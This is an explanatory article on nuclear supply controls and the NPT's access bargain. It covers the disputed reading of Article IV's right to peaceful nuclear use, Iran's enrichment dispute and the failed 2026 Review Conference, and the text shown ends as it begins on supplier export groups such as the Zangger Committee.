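# Access bargains behind nuclear supply controls, and their comparison with AI chip export rules

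## Nuclear supply controls and the idea of an access bargain

Nuclear supply controls are rules by which states that hold nuclear technology restrict or condition its export. They exist because the plants that make fuel for power stations can also make the explosive material for a bomb. Since the 1950s, the states that hold the technology have usually paired these restrictions with benefits, such as help with reactors, fuel, medicine and research, for states that forgo nuclear weapons. An access bargain is an exchange of this kind, in which states accept limits on a technology and are promised access to its permitted uses. The largest is in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Governments have argued ever since over whether the holders of the technology kept their promises, and a similar argument has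 recently begun over United States export rules for AI chips.

### Why civil and military nuclear work overlap

Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. World Nuclear University (2025), an industry training body, estimates that about 89% of the world's reactors need a higher share of uranium-235, usually 3 to 5%. To enrich uranium, the operator converts it into a gas and uses the slight difference in mass between the isotopes to split the gas into two streams, one richer in uranium-235 and one poorer, according to IEER (2004), an American research institute. Centrifuges are one way to do this. A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers chain many together. The Belfer Center's *The Iran War* describes how each machine passes its slightly enriched gas forward to the next and its slightly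 depleted gas back to the one before.

Reactor-level uranium is low-enriched uranium (LEU), which can't be made into a practical bomb because a chain reaction needs more material at lower enrichment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defines highly enriched uranium as starting at 20% and weapons-grade uranium as about 90%. It adds that 90% material also has a civilian use, since some research reactors use it to produce medical isotopes.

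The work is very unevenly spread along that scale. Getting from natural uranium to 3–5% takes much more effort than getting from there to 90%, according to NTI's *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A count of atoms gives the intuition. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To bring the mixture to 4%, a plant has to strip out some 825 atoms of uranium-238. To bring what is left to 90%, it has to strip out only about 167 more. (This ignores the uranium-235 that a real plant loses in its waste stream, and atoms removed are only a rough stand-in for effort.)

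A nuclear weapon needs far less uranium-235 than a large power reactor's yearly fuel contains. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes and assists peaceful uses, uses a measure called a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some analysts think these values are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates that a technically advanced state could build a 20-kiloton weapon with 5 kg of highly enriched uranium. A large, one-gigawatt power reactor takes about 20 tonnes of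 enriched fuel a year, according to World Nuclear University. At 4% enrichment, that fuel contains about 800 kg of uranium-235, more than thirty times the IAEA's 25 kg.

A state with its own enrichment plant is closer to a bomb than one that buys its fuel abroad, because it has the machines to enrich its low-enriched uranium further and most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade is already done. This comparison covers only capability. NTI cautions that the time needed to produce a bomb's worth of material matters only once a government has decided to seek a weapon.

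Plutonium provides another route to a weapon. While uranium fuel sits in a reactor, some of its uranium-238 turns into plutonium. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the spent fuel, and the owner can then use it in new fuel or in a weapon. According to the lecture notes *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, warned the United Nations in the late 1950s that governments that acquired power reactors would find it increasingly hard to resist domestic pressure to go on to make nuclear weapons.

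### From secrecy to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States built the first atomic bombs in wartime secrecy, with help from British and Canadian scientists. By December 1953 secrecy had failed as a means of control. In *Atoms for Peace*, his speech to the UN General Assembly that month, President Eisenhower (1953) conceded that the American monopoly had ended several years earlier, that the Soviet Union had exploded a series of atomic devices, at least one of them involving thermonuclear reactions, and that the knowledge would in time reach other states, "possibly all others". He proposed that the governments with nuclear stockpiles give part of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would guard it and allocate it to peaceful work in agriculture and medicine, with electricity for "power-starved areas" as a special purpose. He asked very little of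 the recipients and counted it a merit that the plan could begin without a worldwide inspection system.

This led to the creation of the IAEA. States approved its Statute on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Article II gives the agency two jobs: to spread the benefits of atomic energy, and to ensure "so far as it is able" that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Governments still disagree about how to balance the two. On the Statute's anniversary, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that safeguards take most of the regular budget, while technical cooperation depends on voluntary funding. Iran had its own interest in making this complaint, since it was in a bitter dispute with the inspectors at the time.

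Under the Statute alone, the agency could inspect only what it had supplied or what states asked it to inspect, so a state that built a plant by itself did not have to accept inspection. *International Nuclear Controls* harshly criticises the whole Atoms for Peace programme for being concerned with a huge Soviet arsenal while overlooking the danger of a few bombs in a smaller state's hands, and for promoting the technology that such a state would need. The obvious reply is Eisenhower's own premise that the knowledge would spread anyway. Both claims are hard to test because nobody can observe the 1960s without the programme.

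The treaty began from the opposite worry, that more states would acquire nuclear weapons. In 1958 Aiken put a resolution on this danger before the General Assembly. He came to argue that states with the weapons should not pass them on and that the others should not seek them. He saw no need to compensate the others for their restraint, because they too would be safer if the spread stopped. The negotiators who finished the treaty a decade later disagreed and included promises to the restricted states.

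The result, in the text published as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* by the UN's disarmament office, contains three undertakings that diplomats commonly describe as an exchange:

- **No weapons.** Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II), and nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer them or help others to get them (Article I).
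- **Disarmament talks.** All parties promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament (Article VI).
- **Peaceful use.** All parties keep a right to civil nuclear energy and promise to facilitate exchange for that purpose (Article IV, whose wording the next section examines).

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. No state can meet that test later, so the inequality will last as long as the treaty stands unamended. The restricted states can point to the other two undertakings as what they get in return.

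Hibbs (2013), in *Strengthening Legitimacy and Political Will for Nuclear Trade Controls*, reports that nearly all parties understand the treaty as a bargain in which the "haves" disarm and share their peaceful nuclear knowledge, and the "have nots" forgo the weapons. *International Nuclear Controls* objects that describing the treaty as three equal pillars is diplomatically convenient but hides a conflict between negotiators who feared the spread of weapons and those who feared the superpowers' arms race. The treaty's articles lend this objection some support, because they make the right to peaceful use depend on keeping the promise not to acquire weapons, but don't make that promise depend on receiving technology or on anyone's disarming. A state that feels cheated can withdraw under Article X on three months' notice, but only by declaring that extraordinary events have jeopardised its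 supreme interests.

### What safeguards check

Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting and inspection of nuclear material. Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept them on all such material in all its peaceful activities, including plants it built without help. This closes the gap that the Statute had left. The sole purpose of safeguards is to verify that the state is not diverting material to explosives. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within a set time, early enough for other governments to react, but they cannot prevent one. The treaty's own supply control is also in Article III, which bars parties from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will cover the material. Exporting states later agreed on stricter conditions among themselves.

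Enrichment and reprocessing remain legal under these rules. A party may run a plant, build up a stock of fissile material under inspection, and then give three months' notice of withdrawal. Many later supply controls were attempts to deal with that possibility.

Another difficulty is that inspectors can count what a state has declared more easily than what it has not. An IAEA conference resolution says that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations. It treats the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, as a very important instrument for checking completeness. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, of which 144 also had Additional Protocols.

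*الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language news report from Sada El-Balad, relays the agency's findings for 2025, which show what the protocol adds. For 75 of the 138 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the other 63, it could vouch only for declared material because its evaluations were still going on. It also vouched only for declared material in 32 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty accept safeguards by voluntary offer, and inspectors there look at selected facilities.

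### What counts as an access bargain

In an access bargain, states accept a limit and are promised access to the technology's permitted uses in return, on stated terms open to a class of states. Not every transfer of nuclear technology is part of such a bargain. A government that trains another country's radiotherapists and asks for no restraint in return is giving aid. A company that sells a reactor for money is making a commercial sale, though the sale may take place inside an access bargain, as every reactor export under Article III does. A powerful state that wins over one reluctant government with a loan or a security guarantee is making a side payment, which other states in the same position cannot claim.

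Bargains that fit this description still differ greatly in their value to an excluded state, meaning one bound or affected by a supply control that it had little or no part in writing. Five questions help distinguish them: what is promised, to whom, on what condition, who decides, and what remedy exists if the promise is broken.

The IAEA's Statute is a convenient test case. It promises help in securing materials, equipment and services for peaceful nuclear projects, and any member or group of members may apply. Applicants must explain the project and must not use the help for military purposes, which safeguards are meant to check. The agency may not add political or economic conditions incompatible with the Statute. The Board of Governors decides, by majority vote on most matters. The outgoing Board picks the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member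 from any region those ten leave out. The full membership elects 22 more, so the technology holders are assured seats but not a majority.

The Statute is much weaker on remedies. It has an article on settling disputes, but a refused applicant would have trouble identifying a breach, because the agency "may" arrange supply and members "may" offer material. Members do not have to put material at the agency's disposal, though one that has done so must deliver it on request.

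### Legitimacy, and what a signature can prove

Supporters of access bargains often claim that the bargains make restrictions legitimate, and testing that claim requires a definition of legitimacy. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd distinguished three reasons a state may obey a rule: it fears punishment (coercion), it calculates that obeying serves its interests (self-interest), or it believes the rule is rightful and ought to be obeyed (legitimacy). Legitimacy in this sense depends on what the obeying state believes, whether or not outsiders think the rule is just. The belief can come from the rule's content or from how the rule was made, and the way rules are made is a persistent problem for excluded states.

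A state's motive for complying should show in its behavior. Hurd expects coerced states to break the rules when nobody is watching, and self-interested states to comply only while they benefit. A state that has internalized a rule as legitimate complies out of habit and needs special thought only to break it.

A promise of access could work through either gain or belief. One government might sign because reactors are worth more to it than bombs it never planned to build. Another might want no reactor but think a treaty that shares the benefits is fairer than one that does not. Hurd argues that fear, gain and belief can all produce the same compliance, so counting who complies cannot distinguish between them. He suggests also looking at the reasons governments give for obeying, the excuses they give for disobeying, and whether others defend the rule, but warns that each kind of evidence can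 be interpreted in more than one way.

Iran's safeguards agreement under the NPT, for example, entered into force on 15 May 1974 (IAEA, 2026). In June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. A year later France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States complained that Iran had not let inspectors into its most sensitive sites, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, for a year, and that the agency could not verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). All four governments are parties to the dispute, and the United States had bombed the sites. But a Reuters report carried in Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026), also describes the fate of the uranium as undeclared and the bombed sites as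 closed to inspectors.

Throughout, the four governments still held Iran to its agreement as a party to the treaty. Iran may have stayed in because it feared that leaving would bring further attacks, or because membership protected its civil programme. It may also believe that others are violating its rights under the treaty; Hibbs notes that Iran has cited Articles IV and VI in arguing its case since 2003. On Hurd's approach, this is some evidence, since a government that defends itself by citing a rule at least expects its audience to give the rule weight. But it could equally be lip service, and Iran's signature is compatible with all these motives.

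## What Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises

The first paragraph of Article IV of the NPT preserves the parties' right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the second commits them to help one another use it. Governments have quarrelled over both paragraphs since the 1960s, partly because "a right to nuclear technology" can mean several things. It can mean a liberty, such as the liberty to enrich uranium, which other states may not forbid under the treaty. It can mean a claim to cooperation, in which case other states owe some help with civil nuclear work but may choose which help to give. It can also mean a claim to a particular technology, such as centrifuges, which some supplier then has a duty to hand over. A state can have the liberty to enrich uranium without having a claim to centrifuges.

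### The wording, phrase by phrase

Article IV opens with the words "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting the inalienable right". This wording assumes that states already had a right to use nuclear energy peacefully, rather than creating one, and rules out reading the treaty as taking it away. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) says the right comes from each state's sovereign power to use its natural resources for its own ends. Goodman spent thirty years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, but delegates from very different governments took the same view in the 1960s. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the talks, quotes a Romanian delegate who called the right inherent in every state's sovereign right to independent economic development. Rich states cared about the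 right as much as poor ones did. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, told his parliament in April 1967 that the country's future as a modern industrial state depended on the peaceful use of the atom.

Article IV limits the right it calls "inalienable". The right covers nuclear research, production and use "for peaceful purposes", and parties must exercise it "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*, notes that "inalienable" ordinarily describes something nobody can take away, but that philosophers have long disputed whether even the right to life is absolute in that sense.

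Romania worried that "without discrimination" was too weak and in October 1967 proposed adding "on a basis of equality". Canada's delegate answered that the two phrases meant the same thing, and Romania dropped the proposal. On that reading, the treaty gives all parties the same freedom to pursue civil nuclear work.

Article IV makes the right to peaceful nuclear energy conditional on "conformity with Articles I and II", which ban the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices. Shaker reads this condition narrowly, as requiring only that a state observe those bans. The paragraph doesn't mention Article III, which requires safeguards, but a state that refused inspection would be in breach of the treaty anyway, and the 2000 Review Conference's final document listed Article III alongside Articles I and II.

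In the second paragraph of Article IV, each party undertakes to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and each has a right to take part in it. The undertaking is legally binding, but the word "possible" gives parties room to limit what they share. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a Senate committee that parties would have to cooperate only as far as they were able, and that what they got in return might be a factor. Some governments, including Jamaica's, denied that an exchange had to be reciprocal. This disagreement mattered a good deal to countries with little nuclear knowledge to trade.

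Under a further sentence of Article IV, parties "in a position to do so shall also co-operate" in developing peaceful applications of nuclear energy, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. This is the closest the treaty comes to a duty to give aid. But it sets no amount and no test of which states are in a position to contribute, so each government judges its own capacity. Canada said at the time that nobody intended a programme of unlimited gifts.

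Of the five questions that help to compare access bargains, Article IV is fairly clear on who receives the promise and on what condition. Every party receives it, provided its nuclear work stays peaceful and within the treaty's other rules. The parties promise to leave one another free to do such work and to make some effort to help. The treaty doesn't specify how much effort, so in practice the supplier decides. A party that thinks it has received too little can complain at the review conferences, held every five years or so, or withdraw.

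### What the negotiators added and what they refused

Much of this vagueness was deliberate. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the treaty's drafts together and jointly chaired the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, where governments negotiated most of the treaty. Their draft of August 1967 contained only a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of "information". The other delegations spent the next nine months trying to get more.

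Mexico got the words "scientific and technological" added before "information" in the January 1968 draft. Nigeria wanted a duty instead of only a right to participate. Its delegate argued that participation requires dialogue, and that a right to participate is empty if the parties who would make it meaningful have promised nothing. The United States at first saw no need for the change and said that any such obligation had to be general, but it gave way by the end of May 1968. The final draft contained both the duty and the right, and the American representative described the result as "a commitment to action by nuclear Powers" and by all others able to contribute.

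Italy had a more practical worry about fuel supplies. It had little coal or oil, it remembered how hard it had been to get German coal during the Second World War, and several of its planned reactors would depend on fuel from abroad. In February 1968 it proposed a separate paragraph on the supply of nuclear materials and equipment, arguing that states giving up nuclear weapons had to be able to count on such supplies at all times. Many non-nuclear-weapon states supported the idea, but the drafters instead added "equipment" and "materials" to the list of things to be exchanged. Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had suggested a more far-reaching plan in August 1967. The nuclear-weapon states would commit themselves to transferring set amounts of fissionable material to the others, and a UN fund would pay for civil projects. Shaker reports that delegates praised this plan highly but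 never seriously examined it.

Italy did get some reassurance outside the treaty. The preamble of the General Assembly resolution commending the finished treaty says that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear materials, as well as equipment for processing, using and producing them. This is the most generous assurance in the record, but it is not part of the treaty and does not say who must supply the materials or equipment.

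Critics of enrichment rely most on a different failed proposal. According to an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, Mexico proposed an amendment guaranteeing access to the "entire fuel cycle", but the negotiators rejected it. The article says British, Swedish and Burmese delegates explained the rejection by arguing that making fuel was too close to making bombs ever to count as peaceful. Energy Central, an energy industry site, attributes the demand to several developing countries in 1967. Shaker records that in May 1968 Mexico also asked for a "right to access" alongside the right to participate. The final text does not include those words.

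The failure of these proposals is good evidence against a claim to particular technology, but poor evidence that the treaty forbids enrichment, because a state that asks for guaranteed access and fails to get it is still free to build for itself. The statements that critics usually quote from the three delegates also came before there was an Article IV to amend. They appear in Robert Zarate's chapter of Sokolski's *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010). The British statement is from September 1962. The Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, asked in February 1966 on which rung of the ladder towards a weapon governments should place the block, and a Burmese delegate replied a month later that giving up weapons would in effect mean giving up the production of fissionable material. The delegates plainly saw the danger, and some would have preferred a stricter treaty, but the final treaty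 does not ban the production of fissionable material.

According to Goodman, who draws on Shaker, American negotiators told other governments that the treaty did not prohibit enriching uranium or stockpiling the product if both were under safeguards. The Johnson administration repeated this to the Senate in 1968 when it sought consent to ratify the treaty. Goodman considers these statements authoritative because the two co-chairs wrote the text and decided together how to answer amendments. The Americans also gave their allies a set of written answers, which began with the general rule that the treaty "deals only with what is prohibited, not with what is permitted".

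They told other governments just as clearly that the promise to facilitate exchange would not override existing laws, patents or export policies, and would not compel any supplier to provide material or technology. So before the treaty entered into force, its co-author had accepted the liberty and a loose claim to cooperation, but had refused a claim to any particular technology.

### The argument that the treaty protects enrichment

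Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, has made the fullest legal case for the recipients. Joyner (2011), in *Joyner on the NSG*, summarises a book in which he applied the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard rules for interpreting treaties, to the NPT. With its steps written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The treaty has three purposes of equal weight (non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use), and each article has to be read in the light of all three.
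2. Article IV recognises a legal right, not a privilege that suppliers may grant or withhold.
3. The right extends to the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing.
4. Only the treaty's own conditions can limit the right. (Joyner leaves this step implicit.)
5. Suppliers that add further conditions prevent trade that the right protects, and therefore act unlawfully.

He gives examples of such conditions: requiring a buyer to adopt the Additional Protocol, making supply depend on the buyer's compliance with its safeguards agreement, and pressing the buyer to get its nuclear material only from a multilateral fuel bank or enrichment centre. He says these measures infringe the first paragraph of Article IV and "arguably" breach the duty to facilitate exchange in the second. Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control scholar who published the essay on his own website, introduced it by saying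 that he could not disagree more.

The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of mostly developing states that speaks jointly at NPT meetings, makes a similar case. In a working paper for the 2026 Review Conference, which Pandey quotes, its members assert that each party has a sovereign right to define its energy policies, "including fuel-cycle policies". Iran goes further in its own paper of March 2026. It describes the right as covering all peaceful nuclear activities, including enrichment and reprocessing, and insists that others uphold it "without any condition or discrimination".

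Both papers can cite agreed documents. The parties' 1975 Review Conference reaffirmed that nothing in the treaty affected the inalienable right. In 1978 a special session of the General Assembly declared that non-proliferation measures should not jeopardise the full exercise of that right. The 2010 Review Conference called for each country's choices to be respected without jeopardising its fuel-cycle policies. Under the Vienna Convention, the parties' later agreements about a treaty's meaning count in interpreting it. These texts therefore lend some support to the recipients' argument, although their wording was loose enough for every government to accept.

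### What the text settles and what it leaves open

The claim that the right covers enrichment is much stronger than its critics allow. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, point out that no such right appears in the treaty. That is true, and it defeats a claim to receive enrichment technology. It does little to show that parties may not enrich, because the treaty leaves them free to do what it does not prohibit. Article IV doesn't mention power reactors either, and nobody concludes that parties may not build them.

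The text also gives the recipients some support. The right in Article IV extends to "production", and Article III sets terms on which parties may export equipment for producing "special fissionable material", a category that includes enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Those terms would be odd if the drafters had thought that non-nuclear-weapon states could never lawfully own such equipment. Even Henry Sokolski, who has long argued against a right to make nuclear fuel, concedes that most foreign ministries read Article IV more broadly than he does. In his 2010 book, he lists Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil, South Africa and the United States alongside Iran as countries that take the broader view.

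Zarate's more ambitious reply starts from the preamble, in which the parties affirm that the *benefits* of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all. On his reading, "without discrimination" refers to benefits, so governments may withhold a technology as long as they supply its benefits in some other way, such as by selling fuel to a state without centrifuges. He adds that the right protects an activity only if it makes economic sense, carries a low risk of proliferation and is open to effective safeguards.

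He takes the treaty's treatment of peaceful nuclear explosions as his model. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and mines with nuclear charges, and Brazil tried twice to amend Article IV so that every party could develop such explosives. The negotiators refused because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. Instead they wrote Article V, under which nuclear-weapon states would provide any benefits of such explosions to the other parties at low cost. A Polish delegate argued that this was a question of procedure and took no right away from anyone. By 1995 the parties had recorded that the benefits had never materialised and that nobody had asked for the service.

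The comparison partly supports Zarate's reading, because it shows that the negotiators accepted sharing a technology's benefits while withholding the technology itself. But when they wanted to do this, they expressly banned the technology and wrote a separate article about the substitute, and they did neither for enrichment. Zarate does have evidence that Article IV and the preamble belong together, since the American delegate introduced the article in 1967 as an elaboration of the preamble's principle about benefits. But a preamble is a weak basis for a restriction. The same paragraph of the preamble contains another promise, about the civil by-products of weapons research. Switzerland wanted that promise made binding in the body of the treaty, but it stayed in the preamble.

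His point about safeguards is harder to dismiss. Sokolski and Squassoni argue that inspectors cannot detect a diversion from a fuel plant early enough for anyone to stop a bomb, and that a state with such a plant could make bombs within weeks or months. In the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which they cite, veterans of the wartime bomb project concluded that inspection could never make national fuel plants safe. If they are right, inspectors can verify that a plant is peaceful today but can say little about whether it will be next month. The treaty protects "peaceful" activity without defining the word, so its text doesn't settle whether such a plant qualifies. The American drafters, at least, took the treaty to permit enrichment under safeguards.

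The recipients' argument is weakest on what suppliers must provide. Christopher Ford, then a State Department official, gave the standard American reply in a speech to the 2005 Review Conference, *NPT Article IV* (Ford 2005). He said that the phrase "fullest possible" allows for limits on cooperation, and that no party has to give a particular state any particular form of help. He also argued that suppliers have duties of their own. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make a weapon, so those that supply such a state have to consider what it intends.

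The negotiating record supports Ford on both points. One condition on Joyner's list is that a buyer comply with its safeguards agreement. It is particularly hard to see why suppliers may not insist on this, since Article III already obliges the buyer to accept safeguards. Shaker remarks that almost any nuclear assistance could be useful to a weapons programme, and that safeguards allow peaceful trade to go on despite this. The risk in Ford's reasoning is that, if every useful transfer might count as forbidden assistance, suppliers could cite Article I to refuse nearly everything, and the promise in Article IV would be worth nothing.

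A weaker version of Joyner's complaint therefore still stands. One supplier that refuses one sale breaks no promise, but if all the states that hold a technology agreed on terms that few buyers could meet, it would be fair to ask whether they were still facilitating the fullest possible exchange. The treaty sets no threshold for how restrictive such terms can be. Goodman sees little evidence that export controls have infringed anyone's rights, and notes that suppliers think controls help trade by giving sellers confidence. The wording of Article IV cannot settle whether this is right, because it depends on how the rules work in practice.

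The ranking of the treaty's purposes is also disputed. Joyner gives all three equal weight, while Ford told the conference that non-proliferation "must be foremost". The weapons condition in Article IV supports Ford's view, but that doesn't mean suppliers may discount peaceful use whenever it conflicts with non-proliferation.

### Iran's claim to enrich

Iran is the hardest test of these readings because it has invoked Article IV for two decades while its compliance with the safeguards required by Article III has been in dispute. It signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, and the United States encouraged its early nuclear programme. In the 1970s President Gerald Ford's administration came close to letting the Shah reprocess American-supplied fuel. The programme lapsed after the 1979 revolution, and Iran later revived it with help from Russia, China and the black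 market run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work. Iran temporarily suspended enrichment during negotiations. In September 2005 the agency's Board of Governors formally found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The United States went further and concluded that Iran had intended the secret programme to produce weapons, which would breach Article II. In 2011 the agency reported information about possible military dimensions of the programme.

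On the liberty reading, Iran's offence was secrecy, not enrichment. If Iran had built the same plant openly and under inspection, the treaty would have given other states no ground to object. Goodman concludes that whether Iran may enrich depends on the prohibitions and duties in Articles I to III, and that Article IV adds nothing once a state has broken them. Inspected activity is presumed peaceful, and Iran lost that presumption by hiding some of its work.

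The treaty has no rule for how a state regains the presumption. It sets no period of good behaviour and gives no body the power to declare that a right has lapsed or revived. Governments have therefore settled the matter by bargaining. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran under its UN Charter powers, which do not depend on the NPT. Then in 2015 Iran and six powers agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which allowed Iran to enrich uranium up to 3.67%. The United States later withdrew, and Iran raised its enrichment to 60%, which Pandey interprets as both a protest and a negotiating tactic.

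American officials have described the law differently over the years. Sokolski and Squassoni complain that senior figures under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama publicly conceded that Iran had a right to enrich. Yet National Review's *There Is No International-Law ‘Right’ to Enrich Uranium* quotes John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, saying in August 2015 that the treaty "is silent on the right to enrich", which is close to what Ford had said ten years earlier. Energy Central reports that in April 2026 the American delegate Christopher Yeaw called Iran's right to enrich "imaginary". Kerry's words fit what Johnson's officials told the Senate, because a treaty that doesn't mention enrichment leaves it permitted. Yeaw's claim fits what they said only if he meant that Iran had no entitlement to receive the technology, or that Iran in particular had forfeited its liberty by its conduct.

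The treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, so whether it protects Iran's production of 60% material depends heavily on whether the purpose is peaceful. In 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 6,024 kg of uranium enriched to at most 5%, the range that power reactors use, besides the now unverified 440.9 kg at up to 60%. The same kind of machine produced both. A civil programme has an obvious use for the first stock, but Iran has offered no civil need for the second that convinces its critics. One of the warning signs that Ford listed in 2005 was a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes and a great deal of sense for weapons. This is evidence about Iran's purpose, but Iran denies that it has ever sought a bomb.

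On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that day and the visit never took place. Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, reports that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. The United States joined the 2025 campaign. A second war began on 28 February 2026, two days after Oman's foreign minister reported significant progress in talks between Washington and Tehran.

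Iran argues that the attacks violated its rights under the treaty, but Article IV is a shaky basis for this claim. Its first paragraph governs how states may interpret the NPT, so it stops them from citing the treaty as a reason to ban peaceful work. It contains no rule about the use of force. Iran has stronger arguments under the UN Charter and the laws of war, which many governments, though not all, believe prohibit attacks on nuclear facilities. Still, a government deciding whether the bargain is worth keeping may not care which law the attacks broke. Iran had accepted inspection, and two nuclear-armed states, one of them outside the treaty, bombed sites that were under safeguards. Pandey cites Iranian media reports that a bill to leave the NPT was before parliament by late March.

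### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty. On the first day, the United States objected at length when the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran as a conference vice-president, a largely ceremonial post. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, then took a final document through five drafts, cutting it from thirteen pages to eight.

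Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe how the conference failed to agree on a final text. The last draft contained the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told them anonymously that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded sites. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward for adoption.

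The disputed sentence added almost nothing legally, because Article II already forbids Iran, like every other non-nuclear-weapon state, from acquiring nuclear weapons. The sentence mattered because it named one country, and because the same document no longer mentioned the attacks on that country. The conference left open whether Article IV covers enrichment, but that question did not cause the breakdown. Goodman had predicted before the meeting that wording on peaceful-use rights could win consensus only if it repeated the treaty without elaboration.

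Observers disagree about how much of the failure to blame on Iran. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026), Goodman writes that the meeting deadlocked over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also lists Iran first but suggests that another dispute might have blocked the document anyway. Russia wanted to delete text on North Korea, delegates still disagreed about the occupied Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine, and the five nuclear-weapon states had removed calls for disarmament talks. When Viet asked for agreement on procedural improvements alone, Russia, China and Iran blocked those too. The next conference is due in 2031.

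Review conferences are the main forum the treaty provides for a state that believes others have broken Article IV. The conferences work by consensus, so any accused party can block a finding.

Diplomacy outside the conference has progressed since then but has not resolved the legal dispute. On 17 June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding that gave them until mid-August to reach a new agreement, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Beyond alarmism* (2026). Soon afterwards, the IAEA's director general said that the deal gave his inspectors access, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said that there were no plans to admit them, according to the Reuters story *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

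By September inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant. That month the agency's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in twenty years. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes a later report in which the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, but said that without Iran's cooperation it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. The agency urged Iran to readmit inspectors in gradual steps, which it hoped would help lead to a wider agreement.

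## Rules the suppliers added later and the complaint of technology denial

Since 1971, exporting states have worked through their own informal groups to add conditions to the NPT's one rule on exports, the safeguards requirement in Article III. They adopted most of these conditions after their customers had signed the treaty. A government that ratified it in 1970 and has kept every promise in it may therefore have to meet conditions today that it never accepted. Many developing states call this technology denial, meaning that suppliers withhold technology from them for political or commercial reasons. How fair the charge is depends a good deal on the condition, because some place almost no burden on treaty members and others a heavy one.

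### How the conditions grew

Article III covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissionable material, but the treaty doesn't specify which equipment that is. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen states that exported nuclear goods, or expected to, met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to settle the question. They had a commercial reason to agree, since an exporter that read the phrase loosely could sell what its rivals could not. The group, now the 39-member Zangger Committee, drew up a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for IAEA safeguards (Zangger Committee, 2026).

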